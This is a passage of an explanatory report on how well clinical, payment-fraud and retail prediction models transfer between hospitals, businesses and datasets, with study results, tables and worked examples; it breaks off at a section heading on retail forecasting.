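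*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 26,401 admissions at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which had not supplied any of the training data. AUROCs ranged from 0.493 to 0.545, at best barely better than guessing. At a cut-off of 0.5, the networks flagged fewer than 1% of the six-hour periods that children spent in intensive care. They still classified 79% of all periods correctly, because 79% were on ordinary wards.

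The researchers then trained new networks on the hospital's own records, using the same inputs and method, and these had AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.944. The inputs were evidently informative, but admission to intensive care followed local rules. The hospital's intensive care unit takes every child under three who needs continuous drugs to open the airways and every patient who needs hourly neurological checks. Other hospitals may keep such children on a ward, and the number of free beds and nurses also affects where a child goes.

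Local rules may not be the whole explanation. When Patel and colleagues listed the 30 facts that mattered most often to each set of networks, 70% to 80% of the outside networks' list also appeared on the local one. That overlap makes the fall from 0.95 to the level of guessing surprising, and a mismatch in how the databases code drugs or measurements could have contributed. The study also doesn't show how many patients a hospital needs before a local model overtakes an outside one, because the researchers trained the local networks on about three-quarters of the hospital's patients.

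### Two sepsis scores at other hospitals

Sepsis is a state of the patient, but hospitals recognise it partly by what doctors do, such as ordering blood cultures and antibiotics. A diagnosis of sepsis therefore depends on local practice more than death does, but less than the place of care does. In 2018 Epic, which sells hospital record systems, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. That version was a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the developer's own figure. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had used billing codes and the university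 had used clinical criteria.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

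In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital adjust the parameters to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Every site had adjusted the new version locally, so the gain may come from the adjustment, the new kind of model or the better choice of input data and outcomes.

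| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC of the new version | Score above which it catches 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 72% | 0.90 | 37 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 60% | 0.92 | 35 |

Even after local adjustment, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. Only 13% to 26% of patients above these cut-offs had sepsis. The AUROCs also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases.

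Duke University's Sepsis Watch seems to have transferred better to other hospitals. It is a neural network that combines fixed facts such as age with changing ones such as vital signs, and updates each patient's risk every hour (*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*). Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters in the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROCs were between 0.906 and 0.960. Alarms were still often wrong, since roughly 18% to 25% of flagged patients had sepsis, averaged over the possible cut-offs.

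Sepsis Watch appears to have worked well in a community system despite being developed at a university hospital, but the setting was similar. The Duke team designed it for use in an emergency department, and Summa used it in emergency departments, whereas tests of Epic's model usually covered whole hospitals. Wong and colleagues also found their highest AUROCs where most sepsis began in the emergency department.

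The mix of patients alone can produce such a difference. Suppose a model ranks a patient with sepsis above another seriously ill patient 75% of the time. On a ward where everyone is seriously ill, its AUROC is 0.75. An emergency department might see 1,000 people, of whom 20 have sepsis, 380 have other serious illnesses and 600 have sprains and cuts that any model scores low. There, the same model ranks a patient with sepsis above any of the 600 every time and above one of the 380 75% of the time, so its AUROC is 0.90. The researchers in Malcom's account concluded that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. Many small hospitals have such patients.

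## Adding another hospital's data: when it helps and when it hurts

The Dresden experiment kept the outside data the same and varied the number of local stays. A hospital that wants outside data also has to choose whose records to use, and another hospital's records can make a model worse.

### Three databases predicting for a fourth

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care, acute kidney injury and sepsis. They used 334,812 stays from four intensive care databases: one from Amsterdam, plus the Swiss, Boston and 208-hospital American databases from the sepsis comparison. In each test, they trained a network on three databases, tested it on the fourth, and compared it with a network trained on the fourth. Their preprint, *From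 Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), gives the AUROCs.

| Outcome | Target | Best single source | Other three pooled | Local model | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Amsterdam | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Death | Swiss hospital | 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Death | 208 US hospitals | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Death | Boston | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
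| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
| Kidney injury | Swiss hospital | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Kidney injury | 208 US hospitals | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Kidney injury | Boston | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Sepsis | Amsterdam | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| Sepsis | Swiss hospital | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Sepsis | 208 US hospitals | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
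| Sepsis | Boston | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.831 |

The network trained on the other three databases did worse than the local network in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.011 and 0.143. It did better than the best single source on every target when predicting sepsis, but worse on every target for kidney injury.

The training method gives each database equal weight, so adding a poorly matched source can make the model worse than training on a good one alone. For kidney injury in the 208 American hospitals, the Boston data alone gave 0.842, the Amsterdam data 0.675 and the Swiss data 0.640, while the three together gave 0.804. No outside source did well for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital. Low urine output is one of the two signs that define the injury, and the Swiss database records the hourly rate directly, while the researchers had to calculate it for the others. The injury may therefore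 not be identified in quite the same way there.

The last column shows the results of adding the other three databases to the target's own records. For sepsis, the gain over the local model was 0.055 in Amsterdam (764 cases), about 0.015 at the Swiss and Boston hospitals (1,986 and 3,730 cases), and 0.003 in the American group (5,835 cases). Outside data helped most where local cases were fewest, as expected from the break-even sizes.

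A model can also score higher at a new hospital than on its original patients and still do worse than a model trained there. The sepsis network trained on the 208 American hospitals scored 0.741 on their own patients and 0.764 in Boston, but Boston's own network scored 0.816. Sepsis was easier to predict in Boston, so the loss from transfer shows only in comparison with a local model.

Pooled models also often overestimated risk. For example, when the 208 American hospitals were the target, 5.5% of their patients died, compared with 7.3%, 8.2% and 15.8% in the three source databases. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods that favour patterns found in every database over patterns found in only one, but none consistently beat plain pooling. One method, which penalises a network for making larger errors on some databases than on others, raised the AUROC for kidney injury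 at the Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it for the other three targets.

### Heart-surgery patients at a Dutch university hospital

Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, studied a tool that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. It uses boosted trees to predict whether the patient will return to the unit or die within seven days. They trained one model on 19,417 patients from OLVG, a teaching hospital in Amsterdam, one on 10,092 patients from Maasstad, a teaching hospital in Rotterdam, and one on both groups. They tested all three at Amsterdam's university hospital, which also had its own model.

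| Training data | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, heart surgery | AUROC, other patients | Average predicted risk, heart surgery | Average predicted risk, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.669 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.661 | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Both teaching hospitals | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.666 | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| University hospital | 0.765 | 0.773 | 0.681 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
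| *Actual rate* | | | | 2.2% | 9.2% |

The pooled model beat the better of the two sources by 0.006 but remained 0.054 behind the local model. Within each group of patients, it was only about 0.015 behind, so most of the gap must come from comparing heart-surgery patients with everyone else.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect. Heart-surgery patients made up nearly half of the university hospital's patients. If we pair every patient who returned or died with every patient who did not, about half of the pairs contain one heart-surgery patient and one other patient. To produce the AUROCs in the table, the local model must have ranked about 83% of these mixed pairs correctly and the pooled model about 74%. That difference accounts for about 85% of the gap in AUROC.

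The outside models had little chance of getting this right. Maasstad doesn't perform heart surgery, and OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive techniques for it. At OLVG, 4.3% of heart-surgery patients returned or died, about twice the university hospital's rate. Heart-surgery patients also enter and leave intensive care under strict local protocols. The most influential variable in the university hospital's own model was whether staff had measured creatine kinase-MB, an enzyme released by damaged heart muscle, probably because the test identifies patients who have had heart surgery.

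To fix the problem, the hospital would have to recalibrate the model separately for heart-surgery patients and other patients, using its own outcomes for each group. The pooled model predicted an average risk of 8.1%, while the actual rate was 5.9%. Scaling every prediction down by the same factor would leave heart-surgery patients at about 5.0%, still more than twice their real risk, and the other patients at 6.8%, well below theirs.

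At the two hospitals that supplied the data, the pooled model had the same AUROC as each hospital's own model, 0.709 at Maasstad and 0.740 at OLVG. Both hospitals already had data on hundreds of patients who had returned or died. OLVG's model scored 0.705 at Maasstad, almost matching the local model, but Maasstad's model scored only 0.689 at OLVG. OLVG treats the same kinds of patients as Maasstad and also heart-surgery patients, so its data was more relevant to Maasstad than Maasstad's was to OLVG.

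### When a model learns which hospital an image came from

Pooling also lets a model learn which hospital a record came from. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined this with four collections of chest X-rays, each holding between 100,000 and 243,000 images. For nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on four groups of patients, those with and without the condition at each hospital.

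The researchers then compared networks by their accuracy on the group each handled worst. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When they kept the total number of images the same, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply X-rays of 1,000 patients. Pneumonia affects 40% of A's patients and 5% of B's. At both hospitals, a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. At A, 320 of the 440 patients with a shadow have pneumonia, or 73%, so a network trained on A's images labels every shadow as pneumonia. At B, only 40 of the 230 patients with a shadow have it, or 17%. A network that trains on both sets and can tell which hospital an image came from will therefore label a shadow as pneumonia at A but not at B.

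| Patients | Correct after training on A | Correct after training on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 at A with pneumonia | 320 | 320 |
| 600 at A without | 480 | 480 |
| 50 at B with pneumonia | 40 | 0 |
| 950 at B without | 760 | 950 |
| All 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,750 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, but the network now finds none of B's 50 pneumonia patients, down from 40. This may be why an earlier study that Compton and colleagues cite found that training on two hospitals' X-rays improved average accuracy. The shortcut could do more damage at a third hospital if its images happened to resemble B's, because the network would treat its patients as if only 5% had pneumonia, whatever the true rate.

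Real networks can very easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. One network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel square at the centre of an X-ray. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from their training data. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital lowered accuracy for the worst group, accuracy rose for patients who fitted their hospital's disease rate and fell for those who didn't. For most conditions, the harm was greatest when the added hospital had a much lower disease rate than the original, as in the example.

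A common remedy is to equalise the hospitals' disease rates. In the example, discarding 875 of B's 950 healthy X-rays would leave 50 cases of pneumonia among 125 images, or 40%. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discards data.

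The 43% figure depends on how the researchers measured success, because accuracy in a group depends on the cut-off as well as the model. In the example, the pooled network still ranks B's patients with a shadow above those without one, so a lower cut-off at B would identify the missed cases. X-rays may also reveal which hospital they came from more readily than a table of ten facts does, but tables contain such clues too. For instance, Dresden's habit of entering 21% oxygen for patients breathing ordinary air could help a model recognise the hospital.

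### The data addition dilemma

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the general problem. Each new source adds records, which make a model more stable, but it also adds distribution shift, which makes the training data less like the target's. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 stays of its own and borrows from a source at distance δ. If distances simply averaged, a training set of n stays would lie at a distance of

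(1 − 1,500/n) × δ

from the target. With 1,500 borrowed stays the distance is half of δ, and with 13,500 it is nine-tenths of δ. Meanwhile, each extra stay reduces the model's instability by less than the one before. Real measures of distance follow this rule only roughly.

The researchers tested this by predicting deaths in intensive care at 12 of the 208 American hospitals, with 1,500 training stays from each. Adding one hospital's stays to another's could help or hurt. With logistic regression, data from the same hospital raised the AUROC by 0.08 at one target hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

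Shen and colleagues choose sources without training a model for every combination. They use a classifier that predicts whether a record came from the source or the target, the same kind that estimates the divergence in the theoretical error bound. Their score is the average probability the classifier gives source records of coming from the source. It is near 0.5 when the two datasets look alike and near 1 when they are easy to tell apart.

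Across pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of −0.30 with how well a model from the source hospital performed at the target. Models from closer sources tended to do better, but the score explained only about 9% of the variation. Adding deaths to the comparison made almost no difference. Simpler measures, such as differences in death rates or in patients' age, sex and race, had no significant correlation with performance.

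In one case study, a model trained on a hospital's own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three hospitals scored as closest raised it to 0.855, adding the three most distant lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842. This order is expected, but each hospital's test set had only 400 patients, perhaps 20 to 40 of whom died, so chance could easily produce differences this small. For a second target hospital, the three closest hospitals were the same, and so were two of the three most distant, including one with an unusually low death rate of 1.9%. The score may therefore be separating typical hospitals from odd ones rather than finding the best match for a particular target.

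A later measure compares how well models predict, as well as how similar the records look. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2025), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, train a model on each dataset and test it on the other. Their score is

The measure is the average of two differences in error. At the target, it subtracts the target model's error from the source model's error. At the source, it subtracts the source model's error from the target model's error.

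Suppose the source's model is wrong on 14% of the target's cases and the target's own model on 10%, while the target's model is wrong on 13% of the source's cases and the source's own model on 9%. The gap is 4 percentage points in both directions, so the score is 4 points. If customers who received discounts tended to stay with one firm but leave the other, this score would rise, while a classifier that compared only the customers' characteristics might find no difference between the firms.

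Sun and colleagues use the score to sort sources into helpful, ambiguous and harmful, and report that this worked on simulated and real data. But the method needs outcome data from the target, and counting errors works poorly when outcomes are rare. If 5% of patients die, two models that predict survival for everyone are each wrong about 5% of the time, so the hospitals look identical even if they differ greatly.

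### Reading hospital records as text

Pooling requires hospitals to record the same things in the same form, and someone usually has to match their codes by hand. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* avoids most of this work by turning each entry, such as a laboratory result, into a line of text. Its seven datasets come from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. A language model translates Dutch and German words into English one at a time and keeps the original word if the translation is uncertain.

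The text model's average AUROC rose from 0.776 when trained separately on each dataset to 0.788 when trained on all seven together, with gains at every site. Pooling lowered the average for a conventional model that used 48 hand-matched measurements, from 0.780 to 0.774. A hospital would want to compare the pooled text model with the best local alternative, which was usually the conventional model. By that comparison, the average gain was 0.008, and the Swiss hospital gained nothing. Translation contributed little, since pooling the text without it already gave 0.784.

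The researchers also pretrained models on one dataset and fine-tuned them on a tenth of another's training data. The text model and the hand-matched one performed about equally on average, so a small hospital could skip the hand-matching without losing accuracy. However, a tenth of the data ranged from about 540 stays at the smallest site to about 7,900 at the largest, so not every target was small. When fine-tuned on all of the target's data, both models only roughly matched models trained locally from the start.

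Having experts match the records doesn't make pooling much more valuable. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) studied 122,251 intensive care stays at three American health systems. Specialists had converted the records to a common format. The network learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, and a simple regression uses its summary of the patient to predict 12 outcomes. Training on all three systems instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.816. Local models became competitive with multi-site ones at around 3,000 training examples.

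### Varied sources or compatible ones

Results from the four databases give a rough estimate of how much diverse training data helps. Averaged over the 12 combinations of target and outcome, a model trained on one outside database picked at random would have had an AUROC of 0.739. The best database, which nobody could have identified without testing, gave 0.791, and the worst gave 0.687. Pooling all three outside databases gave 0.787. A hospital that doesn't know which source suits it can therefore get nearly the best source's performance by using them all. The pooled model's AUROC would still be 0.045 lower than that of a local model trained on a large hospital's records, which a small hospital doesn't have.

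Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because having more hospitals in the training data makes it more likely that at least one resembles the next hospital to use the model. They cite earlier research on the 208 American hospitals, in which it was hard to find any group of hospitals where a model trained on the others failed. In their view, a new hospital still needs "compatible hospitals" in the training data, and diversity helps mainly by making it more likely that relevant data is included. Data from two Dutch teaching hospitals, for example, was not enough to cover a university hospital's heart-surgery patients.

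The number of hospitals needed probably depends on the outcome being predicted. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) describes networks trained on Taiwanese health records and used to predict outcomes for American patients. With few American examples, they transferred well for heart attacks, pancreatic cancer and lupus, but less reliably for admission to intensive care and readmission. The researchers suggest that disease follows similar biology in both countries, while admissions depend on local practice, as at the children's hospital in Washington. For outcomes that depend on local practice, even a large and varied pool may include no hospital that makes decisions the way the target hospital does.

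## Merchants on a payment platform: fraud detection with few labels

Unlike a hospital, which has to ask other hospitals for their records, a payment platform already holds the payments of all its merchants. But it has few labels, meaning payments that it knows to be fraudulent or genuine. Fraud is rare, and the platform hears of it only after a customer or bank complains. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked fraud on payments made in April and May 2026 through Ant International, which runs payment services for wallets, shopping sites and merchants. Of the reports that had arrived by late October, 66% came within 30 days of the payment and 94% within 90. A new business on the platform therefore soon has many payments but few labels.

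Fang, Chen and colleagues (2020) at Alipay treated fraud detection with few labels as a transfer problem. In *Adapted Tree Boosting for Transfer Learning*, they took decision-tree models from older payment settings and revised them for new ones. Ant International now uses a payment foundation model, a network pretrained without fraud labels on a very large number of payment histories and then adapted to each business.

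### Learning from payments without labels

To score a payment, the network reads up to 300 of the customer's earlier ones. Each comes with an amount, an age in days and 12 other facts about the card, device and network connection. For pretraining, Han and colleagues split each history into the older 60% of payments and the rest. A fixed formula summarises the later part in 24 numbers, which describe the amounts, the timing and how often details such as the card changed. The network reads the older part and learns to pick out the matching summary from a list that includes other customers' summaries.

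Suppose a payment fails, and the customer tries again with a new card, then with another new card on a new device. Over these three payments, the 12 facts had 24 chances to change and changed three times, so the switching rate is 12.5%. A network that can predict such switching from earlier behaviour has learned something useful about fraud without fraud labels.

The other summaries on the list have to be hard to rule out. If one customer made 300 payments and another made three, the network can match summaries by volume alone. Han and colleagues therefore used only candidates with a similar number, size and timing of payments. On one business, the network trained this way later caught 24.62% of fraud, compared with 5.64% for a version trained with random candidates, though they trained each version only once.

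Each business then copies the pretrained network, adds a new final part that estimates the risk of fraud, and fine-tunes all the weights on its own labelled payments. Since pretraining uses no outcomes, it can't carry over another business's link between behaviour and fraud, as a discount model can when discounts mean opposite things at two firms. It can still train the network to detect patterns that don't matter for the target.

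### Measures for rare fraud

Ant International can intervene in only 0.5% of payments without annoying too many honest customers. Han and colleagues therefore measure the share of all fraud that falls in the 0.5% of payments with the highest fraud scores. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a million payments contain 100 frauds, and the platform can check 5,000 of them. Choosing those payments at random would catch 0.5% of the fraud, or about one case in every two million payments.

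Their other measure, average precision, covers the whole ranking but depends mostly on the payments ranked near the top. For each fraud, it takes the share of payments ranked at or above it that are fraudulent, and averages these shares. If the frauds among ten payments rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.75. If they rank fifth and tenth, it is 0.2. A random ranking scores about the fraud rate, so even a useful model can score below 0.01 when fraud is very rare.

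Models with similar AUROCs can differ in ways that matter here. Two versions of the network in Han and colleagues' tests had AUROCs of 0.9205 and 0.9146, but the one with the lower AUROC caught 24.62% of fraud in the top 0.5%, compared with 16.14% for the other.

### Results with fewer labels

The researchers tested three businesses: AlipayHK, a Hong Kong wallet; a global online marketplace; and a pooled group of smaller merchants in fields such as travel, digital entertainment and AI services. These descriptions come from a later paper, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It gives the same payment counts and scores as *TRIDENT-Seq*, so the two papers appear to report one experiment and count as one piece of evidence.

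The table compares the pretrained network with the same design trained from scratch. Each percentage is the share of fraud caught in the top 0.5%, averaged over three training runs.

| Business | Share of training labels | Frauds among them | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlipayHK | 10% | 76 | 3.31% | 27.75% |
| AlipayHK | 100% | 732 | 10.41% | 28.33% |
| Marketplace | 1% | 1,881 | 4.76% | 3.31% |
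| Marketplace | 5% | 9,265 | 5.11% | 5.87% |
| Marketplace | 10% | 18,423 | 4.79% | 6.61% |
| Marketplace | 25% | 45,859 | 5.68% | 8.33% |
| Marketplace | 100% | 183,398 | 7.81% | 9.61% |
| Smaller merchants | 1% | 469 | 4.50% | 4.84% |
| Smaller merchants | 5% | 2,382 | 5.44% | 6.19% |
| Smaller merchants | 10% | 4,671 | 4.67% | 9.14% |
| Smaller merchants | 25% | 11,608 | 5.04% | 10.16% |
| Smaller merchants | 100% | 46,740 | 8.11% | 14.34% |

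At AlipayHK, the pretrained network caught 27.75% of fraud after fine-tuning on 76 cases, while the network trained from scratch on all 732 cases caught 10.41%. Both scores had a standard deviation of about five points across runs, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance in fine-tuning.

Besides the 76 fraud cases, the researchers used another 807 AlipayHK frauds in a fixed validation set to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training. They did this for both networks, so the comparison is fair, but a business with only 76 known frauds would not have such a set.

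A network with 93 million weights is also a poor choice for learning from only 732 frauds, and a simpler model might have done better. Han and colleagues did try boosted trees, using risk indicators that the company had developed over several years. Trained on all the AlipayHK labels, the trees caught only 4.31% of frauds.

AlipayHK probably gained the most because its customers have long payment histories. Nearly every payment there comes with earlier ones, 126 on average. At the smaller merchants, 77% of payments in the test period had no history for the network to use. Pretraining still helped because the other 23% accounted for 86% of the fraud.

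The results for the marketplace and the smaller merchants fit less well with the theory that outside data should help most when labels are fewest. With 1,881 frauds, the marketplace did worse with pretraining than without it, and for both businesses the relative gain was largest at 25% of the labels. One possible reason is that fine-tuning could change every weight with no penalty for moving away from the pretrained values, so a small set of labels may have undone some of what the network had learned. Pretraining was still ahead with all 183,398 marketplace frauds, so the experiment didn't show how many labels it would take for the advantage to disappear. The pretraining data also included the marketplace's own histories, so the marketplace results don't show how much another business's data would help.

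The pretraining method also mattered. Han and colleagues pretrained the same network on the same histories using three earlier methods. With 10% of the AlipayHK labels, the resulting models caught between 2.86% and 3.34% of fraud, about the same as without pretraining. An adapted version of Visa's *TransactionGPT* (2025), which learns to predict a customer's next payment, caught 20.69%. It also beat Han and colleagues' own method on the marketplace when all labels were used, by 11.39% to 9.61%.

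### Marketplace histories or smaller merchants' histories

To find out whose data is most useful, the researchers pretrained three more networks: one on marketplace histories only, one on the smaller merchants' histories and one on an equal mix of the two. Each network got about 1.29 million histories and the same amount of training, so the comparison separates the effect of the kind of data from that of its quantity, which the comparison of sources for the Swiss hospital could not do.

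The table gives the share of fraud caught in the top 0.5%, with the standard deviation over three fine-tuning runs.

| Target | Pretraining data | 10% of labels | 25% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | None | 4.79 ± 0.51 | 5.68 ± 1.73 |
| Marketplace | Marketplace | 5.97 ± 0.78 | 7.85 ± 2.06 |
| Marketplace | Smaller merchants | 5.96 ± 2.48 | 8.70 ± 0.76 |
| Marketplace | Half of each | 6.46 ± 1.81 | 7.98 ± 1.99 |
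| Smaller merchants | None | 4.67 ± 0.51 | 5.04 ± 1.25 |
| Smaller merchants | Smaller merchants | 6.13 ± 0.15 | 7.86 ± 0.61 |
| Smaller merchants | Marketplace | 8.67 ± 1.53 | 6.94 ± 0.26 |
| Smaller merchants | Half of each | 7.15 ± 0.53 | 9.05 ± 1.73 |

With 10% of the labels, marketplace histories helped the smaller merchants more than their own histories did. Han and colleagues point to the length of the histories, which average 29.5 payments at the marketplace and 7.8 at the smaller merchants. In a history of ten payments, the later part has only four, too few to show much about how a customer switches cards or spaces out attempts. With 25% of the labels, the smaller merchants' own histories helped more. Perhaps the network can use only broad patterns when it has 4,671 labelled frauds, as it does with 10% of the labels, but can use patterns specific to these merchants when it has the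 11,608 that come with 25%.

The rest of the results don't support this explanation well. If it were right, the network pretrained on the marketplace would have improved more slowly as labels were added, but its score fell from 8.67% to 6.94%, and its average precision and AUROC fell too. Extra labels from the same business shouldn't make a model worse, so the fall is a sign of noise. Length also doesn't explain the marketplace's own results. Its histories were longer and more relevant to it, but pretraining on them worked no better than pretraining on the smaller merchants' histories at 10% of the labels, and worse at 25%.

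The difference in history length may also be smaller than it looks, because the averages count a missing history as zero payments. If histories were missing as often in the whole sample as in the test period, the remaining histories would average about 34 payments at the smaller merchants and 43 at the marketplace.

A t-test on the three runs per score gives a similar result. If the two sources were equally good for the smaller merchants, a gap as large as the one at 10% of the labels would arise about one time in ten, and so would the opposite gap at 25%. The test understates the uncertainty, because the researchers pretrained only one network per source and the runs differ only in fine-tuning.

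The benefit of pretraining itself is clearer. All 12 pretrained scores beat their baselines without pretraining, although there were only four baselines among them. Averaged over the two targets and two label levels, the networks caught 5.0% without pretraining, 7.0% after pretraining on the target's own histories, 7.6% on the other business's and 7.7% on half of each. The choice of source changed the result by less than a percentage point, too little for this experiment to settle whether varied or similar data is better.

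The businesses also had much in common. One company collected all the data, and every payment had the same 12 facts in the same format, so the conflicting definitions that cause problems in hospital data could hardly arise. The "smaller merchants" were a group whose pooled training data contained 46,740 frauds, and even the 1% sample contained 469. The researchers didn't test a single shop with only a handful of frauds, which is a much harder case.

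*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* reports a separate transfer test on a business whose histories were not in the pretraining data. Compared with training from scratch, pretraining improved AUROC by 0.052 and a "business metric" by 34.5%. The paper doesn't name the metric or the business, so the result is hard to interpret.

### The randomised online test

Ant International also tested its new system on live payments, though this did not test transfer. Between 8 June and 14 October 2026, it randomly divided about 28 million payments among the new system, its existing boosted trees and another neural network. Chargebacks, the refunds that banks force when customers dispute payments, were 37.7% lower as a share of payment value with the new system than with the trees, and total losses were 37.9% lower.

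For the smaller merchants, all three systems at first only scored payments and blocked nothing, because a blocked payment cannot produce a chargeback. The 0.5% of payments that the new system scored as riskiest contained 29.79% of the fraud, compared with 7.39% for the trees. Once the systems began to intervene, the new one had 28.3% fewer chargebacks by value than the trees (95% confidence interval 10.7% to 42.4%). Some late reports were still missing, but this affected all three systems.

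Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new system was better than the old one. The test doesn't show how much pretraining contributed, since no group used the same network without pretraining. It is also unclear which network was tested. *TRIDENT-Seq* attributes the results to its network of 93 million weights. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* gives the same dates and figures for a model with about 7 billion weights, which also uses information about the payment and the links between customers.

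### What other payment companies have tested

Visa trained and tested *TransactionGPT* separately on each of three datasets, so its results don't show whether the model transfers to a new business. Revolut, a digital bank, tested transfer between tasks in *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026). It pretrained one network on the histories of 26 million users and fine-tuned it for six tasks. Fine-tuning raised the share of fraud caught by 17% in relative terms and precision by 8%, compared with training the same design from scratch. The largest gain in the area under the precision-recall curve, 18.6%, came in the task with very few examples, predicting who would open a message about an abandoned loan application. The gains were below 1% for spotting recurring payments and predicting customer profitability.

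At detecting money laundering, Revolut's model scored 47.1% lower than the bank's existing system on a measure that favours precision. Ostroukhov and colleagues explain that the existing system had plenty of labels and could also use links between accounts, while their network processes each customer's history separately. They had not fine-tuned the network for this task, only trained a simple model on its output. All of these tasks come from one bank, so the gains could differ at another organisation.

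*Towards a Foundation Purchasing Model* (Skalski, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of transfer between organisations. It describes a network pretrained at the fraud-detection company Featurespace on 5.1 billion card payments from 180 European banks, then used at three banks in countries where none of the 180 operated. Each of the three trained its own fraud classifier with and without the network's summary of a customer's payments as extra input. At five false alarms per fraud caught, the summaries raised the value of fraud detected by up to 140%. Continuing the pretraining on the new bank's own payments made little further difference.

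All the banks used the same standard message format, which made the transfer easier. Skalski and colleagues didn't compare pretraining on the 180 banks with pretraining on a few similar ones, so their result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the variety of banks and how much from the volume of data. The three banks were large, with 1.8 to 17 million cardholders. If those customers made payments about as often as the ones in the pretraining data, each bank had tens of thousands of frauds to learn from. The researchers didn't repeat the test with fewer frauds.

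## Retail forecasting: one model for many shops and products

A shop's sales record is a time series, a list of numbers in date order, such as the units of one product sold each day. A forecasting model predicts the next numbers from the earlier ones. It needs no separate labels, because each day's forecast can be checked against that day's sales.

The simplest method, the seasonal naive forecast, repeats the last season, so next Saturday's forecast is last Saturday's sales. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the sales level and moves it part of the way towards each new figure. If the level is 10, the shop sells 14 and the smoothing weight is 0.2, the new level is 10.8. Fuller versions update estimates of the trend and the seasonal pattern in the same way. ARIMA, the other standard method, forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors.

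Forecasters traditionally fit a separate model to each time series, an approach they call local. A global model has one set of weights fitted to many series at once. The terms refer to series, not firms, so a retailer that fits a global model to all its products is still using only its own records.

Suppose a global model forecasts next month's sales as 0.6 times last month's sales plus 0.4 times sales in the same month a year earlier. A product that sold 50 units last month and 80 a year ago gets a forecast of 62, and a product that sold 5 units last month and 1 a year ago gets a forecast of 3.4. The model applies the same weights to both products, so the forecasts differ only because the products have different sales histories.

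### Why a shared model can fit unrelated series

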